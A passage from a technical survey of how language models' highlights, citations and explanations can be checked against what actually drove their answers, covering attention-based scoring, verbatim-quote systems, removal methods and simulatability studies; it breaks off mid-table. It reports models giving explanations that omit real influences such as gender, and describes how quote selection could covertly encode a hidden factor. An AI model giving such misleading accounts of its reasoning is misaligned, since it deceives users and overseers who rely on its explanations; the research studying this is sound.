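Attention weights are convenient because the model already computes them, but Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against relying on them in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights without much effect on the output. If very different weights lead to the same answer, the original weights are a doubtful explanation of it.

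Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the rest of the model, which had learned to work with the original ones. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

The models in that dispute were small by current standards. Modern models have many attention heads (1,024 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), and each head computes its own weights. Researchers can therefore ask which heads are informative instead of accepting or rejecting attention as a whole.

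Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the differences between heads with a report on an American football game. They asked Phi-3.5-mini how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards and added that his three field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards long. While it wrote the added sentence, one head attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, but two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the attention of all the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary word.

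### Turning attention into a citation score

Attention-based methods first calculate a score for each head and each source, such as a sentence or document. For head h and source s, they add up the attention that each answer token pays to the tokens of s, then average over the answer's tokens:

M(h, s) = (1 / number of answer tokens) × Σᵢ Σⱼ attention of head h from answer token i to source token j

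They then combine the heads with a set of weights θ:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × M(h, s)

Suppose a model has only two attention heads and answers a question about a landlord's notice period. The first head puts 60% of its attention on the notice clause and 10% on the title of the lease. The second puts 5% on the clause and 70% on the title. Weighting the heads equally gives the title a score of 0.40 and the clause 0.325. Using only the first head gives the clause 0.60 and the title 0.10. The choice of head weights θ can therefore change which passage is highlighted for the user.

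Three recent methods choose θ in different ways. ICR gives every head the same weight. QRHead keeps only the heads that attend most to the relevant documents in a set of training examples, and weights those equally. AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns a separate weight for each head by deleting random parts of many documents and finding the weights that best predict the effects. QRHead therefore favours heads that find relevant text, while AT2 favours heads whose attention predicts influence. These could be different heads, for example if a head finds supporting text that the model doesn't need.

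Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 once per model, on 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, which took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, while a method like ContextCite needs 32 or more runs, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. It performed about as well as ContextCite's approach on questions and summaries. It also worked well on models where average attention did badly, such as Phi-3.5-mini, and when trained on general examples instead of examples from the task.

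AT2's scores predict the effect of deleting text, so they have the same limitations as actual deletion, including low scores for passages that the model used but didn't need.

### Attention against citations that the model writes

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) compared the three attention methods with citations that models write themselves. It tested whether a citation led to the evidence for the answer, not whether that evidence influenced the answer, so a citation could count as good even if the model could have given the fact without the document.

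In Buchmann and Gurevych's main test, models gave short answers to questions from about 20 documents, of which one to four contained the evidence. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly, so a wrong answer couldn't lower its citation score. They also ran two tests with longer material, one with questions about scientific articles and one with summaries of US government reports. In both, they used an automatic checker to determine whether two cited passages supported each statement. The table gives the percentage of the evidence found for short answers and the percentage of supported statements for longer material. Each figure is an average over several datasets.

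| Model | Material | Written by the model | ICR | QRHead | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Short answers | 78.7 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Longer material | 52.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Short answers | 76.9 | 61.4 | 84.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Longer material | 44.9 | 73.9 | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Short answers | 86.8 | 58.9 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
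| Qwen3, 8 billion | Longer material | 53.1 | 55.0 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Short answers | 89.3 | 50.9 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Longer material | 55.9 | 35.6 | 61.7 | 60.1 |

Choosing the attention heads clearly helps. QRHead and AT2 beat equal weighting in every row, although Buchmann and Gurevych used a simplified ICR that omitted a correction step, which had lowered its scores in their early experiments. QRHead and AT2 also beat the models' own citations every time on longer material, but only for the Llama models on short answers.

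Part of this advantage may come from the number of citations. Attention gives every document a score, so a program can always pick a full set. Models tended to cite too few documents when the evidence was spread over several, which lowers the share of the evidence they find even if every citation is good.

Attention works best when the answer repeats words from the source. On questions whose answers appeared verbatim in one document, ICR, QRHead and AT2 each found the evidence at least 99% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model cited the right document 99.9% of the time, but ICR found it only 15.0% of the time, QRHead 61.6% and AT2 79.6%. Attention appears to connect the word "yes" to its source much more weakly than it connects a name or a date.

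Chains of facts cause a similar problem. In one of Buchmann and Gurevych's examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Both documents are needed, but only the second contains the answer. Attention methods were much better at finding the document with the answer than at finding those earlier in the chain, and the models' own citations showed the same weakness.

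When Qwen models reasoned before answering, the attention methods did better if the researchers left the reasoning out of the calculation. This resembles ContextCite's problem with the 34-year-old man, since a model that has copied a fact into its reasoning can read it there instead of in the document.

A method can score well on this test with no information about what the model did, so the test reveals little about what influenced the answer. Dragon, an ordinary search program, ranks documents by how closely they match the question and answer, without using the internals of the model that wrote the answer. On short answers, it found 85% to 86% of the evidence for all six models tested. The only attention method to beat it was QRHead on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although the two larger Qwen models also beat it with the citations they wrote themselves. Combining written citations,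 attention and search raised the figure to between 87% and 94%, which is useful to a reader who wants to check a claim.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can better check whether a highlight marks the text a model used when they already know what it used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses false statements to create such cases. The researchers first asked each model a question without a document to learn what it remembered, then supplied passages that pointed to different answers. One question was where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. A model that remembers "Newport" but answers "Ankara" after reading that the club is based there must have taken the answer from the passage.

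There were four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the model reads | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage that puts the club in Ankara | "Ankara" comes from the passage, "Newport" from memory |
| Irrelevant | A passage that puts a wrestling company in Santiago | "Santiago" comes from the passage, "Newport" from memory |
| Double-conflicting | One passage that puts the club in Ankara and one that puts it in Calgary | Which passage the model used |
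| Mixed | The irrelevant Santiago passage and the Ankara passage | Which passage the model used |

Sun and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and compared four ways of scoring tokens. One, feature ablation, replaces one token at a time with a blank. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the answer's sensitivity to each token as the input changes gradually from blanks to the real text. A third, plain attention, uses the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer.

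The fourth method, MechLight, is the paper's own. For each attention head, it calculates how much the head's output directly raises the score of the model's answer and subtracts how much it raises the score of the rival answer. It then picks the head with the largest difference and highlights the tokens that head attended to.

A good method should rank a passage's tokens higher when the model used the passage than when it didn't, and Sun and colleagues measured this difference in rank. They also asked how well the five highest scores in each passage reveal the source of the answer. If Y is the source and X is the set of scores, their measure is:

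share of uncertainty removed = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the source before seeing the highlight, and I(Y; X) is how much the highlight reduces it. The result is 0 if the highlight gives no information about the source and 1 if it always identifies the source. A third measure, which concerns the exact word, is 1 divided by the rank of the answer token, averaged over the cases in which the model used the passage. First place scores 1 and third place scores 0.33.

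MechLight did best overall, but its highlights still gave little information about the source of the answer. With two passages, it removed 24.9% of the uncertainty, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. With one conflicting passage, feature ablation was slightly ahead, at 19.8% to 16.5%, though its results varied widely between models and datasets. Gradients and plain attention removed only about 9% of the uncertainty, so a reader could barely tell from those highlights whether the model had used the passage or its memory.

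Gradients were better at finding the answer word itself. With one conflicting passage, their median score was 0.310, close to MechLight's 0.345 and well above feature ablation's 0.175. With two passages, gradients averaged 0.436, MechLight 0.526 and plain attention 0.162. But this measure covers only cases where the model took its answer from the passage. A method that always highlighted place names would score well without showing whether the model had used them.

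All the methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. In the dataset with the longest pairs of passages, feature ablation usually failed to put the answer word among its top ten tokens. With two long passages, feature ablation and gradients tended to favour the later one, while plain attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. Any sensitivity to position in the models themselves can't fully explain these biases, because different methods err in opposite directions on the same models.

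Sun and colleagues examined 200 cases in which a method had missed the copied word, and found highlights on punctuation and words like "the", on names and descriptions near the answer, and on the question itself. A highlighted name next to the real answer is more likely to mislead a user than a highlighted "the", because it looks like a sensible choice.

A deletion test can favour a method that fails when the text the model used is known. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain attention had the best comprehensiveness score in three of four comparisons, meaning that masking its top tokens hurt the answer most. Yet it was among the worst methods at revealing which text the model had used.

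These results don't carry over directly to ContextCite or AT2, which Sun and colleagues did not test. Feature ablation removes single tokens, and whole sentences are easier to identify correctly. The study also used small models, some of them old.

MechLight's lead also needs qualifying because the method requires a rival answer, which the test supplies. In ordinary use, someone could get one by asking the model the same question without the document, but if the model gives the same answer both times, there is nothing to compare. Post-rationalization is also hardest to detect in this case, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a reliable standard for determining what the model used when the document agrees with its memory.

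### When a computed highlight is better evidence

A large deletion effect is better evidence of influence than anything the model writes about itself. If deleting a sentence makes the answer much less likely, and deleting others of similar length doesn't, then that sentence mattered to this answer from this model. Anyone with the same access can repeat the measurement. It also works for sentences that don't look like reasons. For example, deleting the weekday of the appointment would show that the imaginary epilepsy model from the first section relied on it.

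The advantage disappears when the effect is small, because a low deletion score doesn't prove that a self-reported highlight is wrong. Attention can't currently settle such cases. It takes little compute to estimate the effect of a deletion from attention, and a user who needs to be sure about one sentence can check the estimate by deleting that sentence. For readers who only want to check a claim, a citation from a capable model, or even a search program, may be more useful than any measure of influence, especially for yes-or-no questions.

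In practice, the choice of method often depends on access to the model. Attention methods need the model's internals, so they can't be used on closed models, as Buchmann and Gurevych point out. ContextCite works without the internals but needs the probability of a fixed answer for each of 32 or more shortened documents, which some companies that sell access to a model don't provide. Without probabilities, an experimenter would have to run the model several times on each shortened document and count how often the answer stays the same, which multiplies the number of runs. Developers can instead do most of the computation during training by using deletion effects to teach a model which passages to cite, as SelfCite does.

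For a single answer from a closed model, it takes less work to start with the passage that the model cites. The user deletes that passage and asks again several times in new sessions, then restores it and does the same with a different passage of about the same length. This tests the passage the model highlighted, but it won't find influential text that the model failed to mention.

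## Verbatim quotes and answers restricted to them

A quote is the easiest kind of highlight to check, because a program can search the document for the exact words. A match rules out invented wording, but it doesn't show that the words support the answer or influenced it. Some systems therefore produce the answer from the quoted text alone, so the rest of the document can't affect it directly.

### What a match proves

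Suppose a model answers that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, and quotes his birth date, "25 February 1943". The quote is in the document, but it doesn't support the answer without the album's release date. A quote that included both dates would support it, but the model may have already known the answer and picked a quote to fit. String matching can't detect either problem, because it only checks whether the quote appears in the document.

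Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, count a quote as verbatim if it copies the source exactly or differs only in details such as capital letters or formatting. They also accept a quote with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the same order. This last rule could let a distorted quote through. If a guideline read "Low-dose aspirin is harmful for some adults. A statin is recommended for adults with diabetes", the quote "Low-dose aspirin … is recommended for adults with diabetes" would pass. This hardly mattered in practice, since for 13 of the 14 models they tested, at most 2.1% of quotes relied on the rule.

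### How systems produce quotes

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, was an early system built around quotes. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to write a claim, the title of a source and a quote from that source, in that order. The probability of the output is therefore:

p(answer, quote | question, documents) = p(answer | question, documents) × p(quote | answer, question, documents)

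The model may have used the quoted passage when it read the documents, but writing out the quote can't have affected an answer it had already written.

To keep GopherCite's quotes exact, a program restricted the model, whenever it was quoting, to tokens that continued the quote as it appears in the document. If "notice of" appears in a document only before "two months" and "termination", a model that has quoted "notice of" can continue only with "two" or "termination". Even without this restriction, about 75% of GopherCite's quotes were exact after a short period of training.

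Further training rewarded answers and quotes that human raters preferred. The model that predicted the raters' preferences received the answer and the quote but not the rest of the document, so the training favoured quotes that would convince a reader. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to guarantee that the quote describes why the answering model made its claim.

Raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence chosen by people. On questions that needed longer explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. Menick and colleagues also paired correct answers from the dataset with sentences picked by a simple program, which looked for the closest match to the words of the question and answer. Raters accepted 51.3% of these pairs, even though no model had produced the answers and so the quotes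 could not reflect a model's reasoning.

Newer products can avoid inexact copying by having software, rather than the model, copy out the quote. Anthropic's *Citations* feature works this way, so every reference is guaranteed to point to a real place in a supplied document. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, which the software doesn't split any further, so the size of the blocks determines how precise a highlight can be.

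According to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, the model still receives the document's sentences together with the user's question. Its answer can therefore draw on any of them, including those it doesn't cite.

### Quotes that cover only part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues measured how often current models' quotes fully support the claims they accompany. They asked 14 models 222 questions based on four US clinical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote for each claim. A DeepSeek model then judged whether the quotes alone supported every point. On a sample of 70 claims, it agreed with two human annotators with kappas of 0.81 and 0.86.

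The study reports two rates:

certified claim rate = claims fully supported by their verbatim quotes / all claims

supported claim rate = (claims fully supported by their quotes + claims with recovered evidence) / all claims

When a claim was partly supported, the judge searched the sections the model had read for text that stated the missing part. A program then checked that this text appeared in those sections.

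| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Certified claim rate | Supported claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes passed the string check, but they fully supported only 244 of its 658 claims. Most of the other quotes covered part of the claim. In one answer, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation. The quote confirmed the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. The judge found the missing evidence in the guidelines for 316 more claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. A reader would often have had to open the guidelines to check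 a claim.

Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which asked for a "short" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's certified rate rose to 54.0%. Two repeat runs with the original prompt had given 43.4% and 43.2%, so the real improvement was probably closer to 11 points than to 17. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which gave its quotes more to support. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words with a verbatim quote, its quotes fully supported 59.3%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

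The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because the judge both selected the recovered text and decided that it filled the gap, while the program checked only the wording. Zhang and colleagues take the recovered evidence as a sign that many claims are grounded in the sections the models read. The claims do agree with those sections, but a model may also have learned standard clinical advice in training. Changing a detail in the guideline and asking again would help show which source the model followed.

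### The right document but the wrong passage

A model can also quote accurately from the wrong part of a document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* with FullCite, a system that requires each claim to come with a document's identifier and a verbatim passage from that document. They tested two small open models on three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields).

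In one version of FullCite, a program restricted the model to tokens that would produce a valid citation and an exact quote, much as in GopherCite. The F1 scores below combine the share of the model's citations that were correct with the share of the correct sources it found. For passages, they measure overlap with the text marked as evidence in the dataset.

| Questions | Qwen3 8B: document | Qwen3 8B: passage | Gemma 3 12B: document | Gemma 3 12B: passage |
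|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 74.6 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| BioASQ | 43.4 | 17.4 | 38.9 | 20.8 |
| ExpertQA | 65.8 | 27.2 | 56.1 | 27.3 |

Both models were better at finding the right document than the right passage. Yeginbergen and colleagues call the models generally effective at identifying relevant documents, which seems generous for scores around 40. The passage scores may be somewhat too low, because a model gets little credit for quoting a different passage that supports the claim equally well. The models also tended to cite documents near the start of the prompt. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents.

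Another version of FullCite let the model write quotes freely and then replaced inexact ones with the most similar passage in the cited document. On ASQA, this raised Qwen's passage score from 12.8 to 61.9. The repair helps a reader find the supporting text, but because the program helps choose the passage, the quote is weaker evidence of what the model relied on.

A system can also drop the generated answer and return only quotes. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for more than 100,000 research papers on language processing. It finds sections that seem relevant to a query and shows the user selected passages from them. Because the system writes no text of its own, it can't misstate a paper by paraphrasing it or give an answer that the quotes don't support. It can still choose irrelevant passages or leave out important ones.

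Recski and colleagues compared the words that models selected with those that researchers had marked in 100 pairs of queries and paper sections. A model with only 150 million parameters, trained for this task on labels from a larger model, had the highest F1 score, at 53.6. The best general language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7. The small model did better mainly because it selected less irrelevant text. It selected nothing in 60 of the 100 sections, and the researchers had marked nothing in 53. With a prompt that encouraged longer selections, a Mistral model found 73% of the marked words, but only 34% of the words it selected were relevant. The test is small, with 20 queries, and the researchers note that choosing the most relevant words is often subjective.

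### Quoting before answering

For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to have Claude extract word-for-word quotes before it does the task. This reverses GopherCite's order. With D for the document and Q for the question, the probability becomes:

p(quote, answer | D, Q) = p(quote | D, Q) × p(answer | D, Q, quote)

The quote can now influence the answer, because it is in the model's context when the model starts to answer. It may well help the model find and use the right passage in a long document. But the second factor still includes D, so every other sentence in the document can influence the answer too.

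The imaginary epilepsy model from the first section cited medical measurements but relied on the weekday of the appointment. If it quotes the patient's white blood cell count before predicting a high risk, the weekday is still in the prompt. Quoting first makes the prediction look as though it followed from the quote, even if the weekday decided it.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system based on the same principle. A model first copies out relevant passages, and a program finds them in the documents and discards any that it can't locate. The model then groups the passages, one group for each planned sentence. It writes the sentences one at a time, basing each on its group of passages and the sentences already written. Each group becomes the citation for its sentence.

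Human raters evaluated a variant that combined the last two steps. They found that its citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences in long answers, compared with 87.6% for a method that cited whole documents. The variant did worse on summaries, at 79.9% against 89.3%, partly because a whole document contains more potential support than a few short passages. Checking the short passages was faster, taking 35 seconds instead of 59 for answers and 22 instead of 47 for summaries.

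However, the system marks the chosen passages within the documents and removes only the text after the last one, so the model can still read the surrounding sentences. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that raters had judged unsupported and found that about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same sentence as a marked passage or in the next one. The model probably took them from there, despite instructions to use the marked text.

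### Answering from the quotes alone

A stricter design runs the model again in a new session with only the question and the quotes. The answer's probability is then p(answer | Q, quote), which is not conditioned on D. If the only quote is the white blood cell count, the weekday can't directly affect the epilepsy model's second prediction.

Researchers use the same second run to test whether a highlight is sufficient, but here the system discards the first answer and gives the user the second, so it no longer matters what drove the first. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the decision is made separately from writing the explanation. Using two runs separates them, and in the second run the model can read no part of the document except the quotes.

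In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola trained two neural networks together. One selected words from a review, and the other predicted the review's ratings from those words alone. The training rewarded accurate predictions and penalised long or scattered selections, which pushed the first network towards a few short phrases. Researchers call this design select-then-predict.

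Its drawback is that quotes lose their context. A pronoun may become unclear, or a recommendation may lose the condition that limits it to certain patients. The clinical results suggest that this would happen often. If Claude Opus 5 had to answer again using only the short quotes it attached, it would have to omit many details, such as when to start taking aspirin, or supply them from memory. Such a system therefore needs fuller quotes than a reader might want to see.

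### How other influences get through

Removing the document doesn't remove the model's prior knowledge. A model that receives only a quote about Harrison's album may still answer 25 because it learned his birthday in training. Recski and colleagues note that language models tend to override retrieved information with prior knowledge. An experimenter can check for this by running the model with no quotes, or by changing a fact in the quote, as in the edit to the lease.

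The choice of quotes can also carry information about text that the second run never sees. Suppose the epilepsy model has learned to associate Monday appointments with high risk, so it quotes abnormal test results from Monday patients' records and normal results from everyone else's. The second run makes a reasonable prediction from these quotes, all of which are accurate, but the weekday determined the prediction. The film review highlight in the first section has the same flaw, because it showed only "disappointed" when "Iran" had determined the verdict.

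If developers train the selecting and predicting networks together, the selection could become a code. The selecting network might pick a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one, and the predicting network could learn which mark goes with which label. The predictions would be accurate and depend only on the selected text, but that text would explain nothing to a person. A language model that selects quotes by following instructions has had no such joint training through which to develop a code with its second run. One-sided selection seems the more realistic risk, because a model that has already reached an answer can easily find quotes that favour it.

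A second run on the quotes can't reveal this problem, because the influence occurs earlier, when the model selects them. An experimenter would have to change something outside the quotes, such as the weekday, and repeat both the selection and the prediction. If the model then selects different test results and the prediction changes, the weekday influenced the prediction through the selection.

### Removing what the explanation left out

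Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, apply the idea of a second run to prose explanations. They call an unfaithful explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it credits something that did not. Their method targets incomplete explanations.

They illustrate the problem with an earlier experiment on GPT-3.5. The model chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

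The method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. The model under test answers the question and explains its answer.
3. The second model identifies the concepts that the explanation doesn't credit, and removes them from the question.
4. The model under test answers the shortened question in a new session, and the user receives this answer and its explanation.

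In the nursing example, the last run would not include the candidates' genders. The method is therefore meant to produce an answer that a hidden influence could not have affected, rather than to make the model report that influence. Unlike a run on quotes alone, it leaves the rest of the text largely intact.

Luo and colleagues first tested the removal method on multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. Without it, explanations acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer in 22.5% of cases for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and 12.0% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. With it, both figures were 100% by design, because the method deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't acknowledge, so only acknowledged hints can still affect the answer.

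A more informative measure compares how much each concept affects the answer with how often the explanation cites it as an influence. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 1 is the best score. The table also includes results for 100 questions from BBQ, a set designed to reveal social biases. The prompts in the "Prompt only" column told the model to ignore the user's opinion when answering the hint questions, and to cite exactly what influenced its answers to the BBQ questions.

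| Questions | Model | No change | Prompt only | Removal | Removal and sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hints | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 | not tested |
| With hints | Gemma 4 12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 | not tested |
| BBQ | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| BBQ | Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| BBQ | Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

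The improvement on the hint questions is large, but these questions suit the method unusually well. The researchers selected questions on which the hint changed the answer, and a hint is easy to remove without affecting anything else. On BBQ the gains were smaller and the uncertainty intervals overlapped, so the evidence that removal helps there is weak. The last column shows results for removal combined with a method that splits the question into sub-questions and answers each in a separate session, which is also meant to help with unsound explanations.

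On BBQ, removal cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model but did not reduce it for the smaller one. The smaller model credited different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the method removed different information on each run and created about as many new hidden influences as it eliminated. The method also depends on the second model to identify and remove concepts correctly. Luo and colleagues add that removing one concept can change the meaning of the remaining text.

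Luo and colleagues' method also has a weakness that they criticise in the sub-question method. There, the model sees the full input when it chooses its sub-questions, so a hidden concept can influence the choice. In their own method, the model sees the full question when it writes its first explanation, which determines what is kept. Suppose the model favours women and its explanation cites whatever helps the female candidate. When she is younger than the man, the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, so the method removes both candidates' ages and the man loses the advantage of his experience. When she is older, the explanation also mentions her age, so the method keeps it. In both cases, the question used in the final run omits gender but still favours the woman.

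## Whether highlights help another model predict the answers

Knowing what drove a model's answer should make it easier to predict how the answer will change when the input does. If a model rejects a loan application and highlights the applicant's short time in work, one would expect it to approve a similar applicant with ten years in the same job. Researchers test explanations by showing them to an observer, usually another language model, and checking whether its predictions improve. They call this simulatability because the observer tries to simulate the model. Most of this work covers prose explanations, which can convey more than highlights, but some of it covers highlighted sentences and words.

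### Predicting with and without the explanation

The experimenter records a model's answer to an input, its explanation, and its answer to a related input. The observer sees both inputs and the first answer, and predicts the second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

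An observer that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so researchers also divide the gain by the share of predictions it got wrong without the explanation:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

For example, an observer might predict 70 of 100 loan decisions correctly on its own and 79 with the explanations. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09, and the normalized gain is 0.09 / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An observer that started at 90 would need to reach only 93 for the same normalized gain. The normalized gain is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make the predictions worse.

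### Eagles, penguins and pork

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test prose explanations on related inputs. In earlier tests, observers predicted the same answer that the explanation was about, so the explanation could reveal it. In the paper's example, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, it is correct about penguins, but its explanation led the reader to predict its answer wrongly.

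GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when asked about pork in Casablanca. It said a bacon sandwich is hard to get there because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. But it also said pork belly is not hard to find there.

People's expectations matched the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 80% of the related yes-or-no questions. This rate had almost no correlation (0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.38. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the answers without the explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

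### Short profiles and 18 models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues added that baseline and the normalized gain. They tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, each input lists 8 to 13 features of a patient, employee, bank customer or census respondent, and the model makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient has heart disease. In the seventh, the model chooses which group of people a self-driving car should hit.

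For the profiles, the related input was another entry from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This avoids combinations that don't occur in real life, such as a retired 30-year-old, which changing one detail in a medical record can create. Five models served as observers, including four of the 18 under test. The table shows results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the observers. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation.

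| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

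Every model's explanations helped another model predict the answers, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain rose steadily with size among the six Qwen models, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest gain. Among the Claude models, the mid-sized Sonnet (33.8%) did better than the smaller Haiku (26.8%) and the larger Opus. Very small models give poor explanations, but above a modest size, larger models aren't reliably better.

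Harry Mayne also led the study in which models could not find the smallest edit to a house's details that would change their own answer. The two results are compatible because an explanation can help an observer just by showing which features matter and in which direction, even if it doesn't show how much they must change to alter the answer.

Some of the gain comes from correcting one kind of error. Without an explanation, the observers often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. The explanation reduced this error from 17%–39% to 12%–20% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Stronger observers made it less often and had less to gain. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 65.0% to 76.9%. These are normalized gains of about 23% and 34%, so the score depends on the observer as well as the explanation.

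The type of question mattered even more. The normalized gain averaged 42.8% on diabetes predictions and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, and the normalized gain for the 12-billion-parameter model was −30.4%.

### When every observer is wrong

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. An observer who believed either model's explanation would have predicted the wrong answer to the swapped version.

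The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after seeing it, which happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. This label is too strong for some of these explanations, because it also covers those that merely failed to help observers who would have been wrong anyway.

Models also answer inconsistently, which limits how well any explanation can help predict their answers. The researchers estimated this limit by having two models answer the same questions many times. An observer who always knew the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's most common answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, more than twice the measured 35.6%. Most of the shortfall is therefore due to something other than inconsistency.

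The pattern of errors is mildly reassuring for someone checking a model for bias. In the income predictions, highly misleading explanations were about as common when the two profiles differed in race, sex or age as when they didn't, though they were more common when the profiles differed in education. But an individual explanation can still leave out the influence of a trait like race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, then gave a different answer when those details changed.

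### Explanations from other models

An explanation might help for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, because any sensible account of why a patient may have heart disease reminds the observer which facts matter. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They also excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The table shows normalized gains for the top three models in each family.

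| Family | Own explanation | Other models' explanations | Difference in points |
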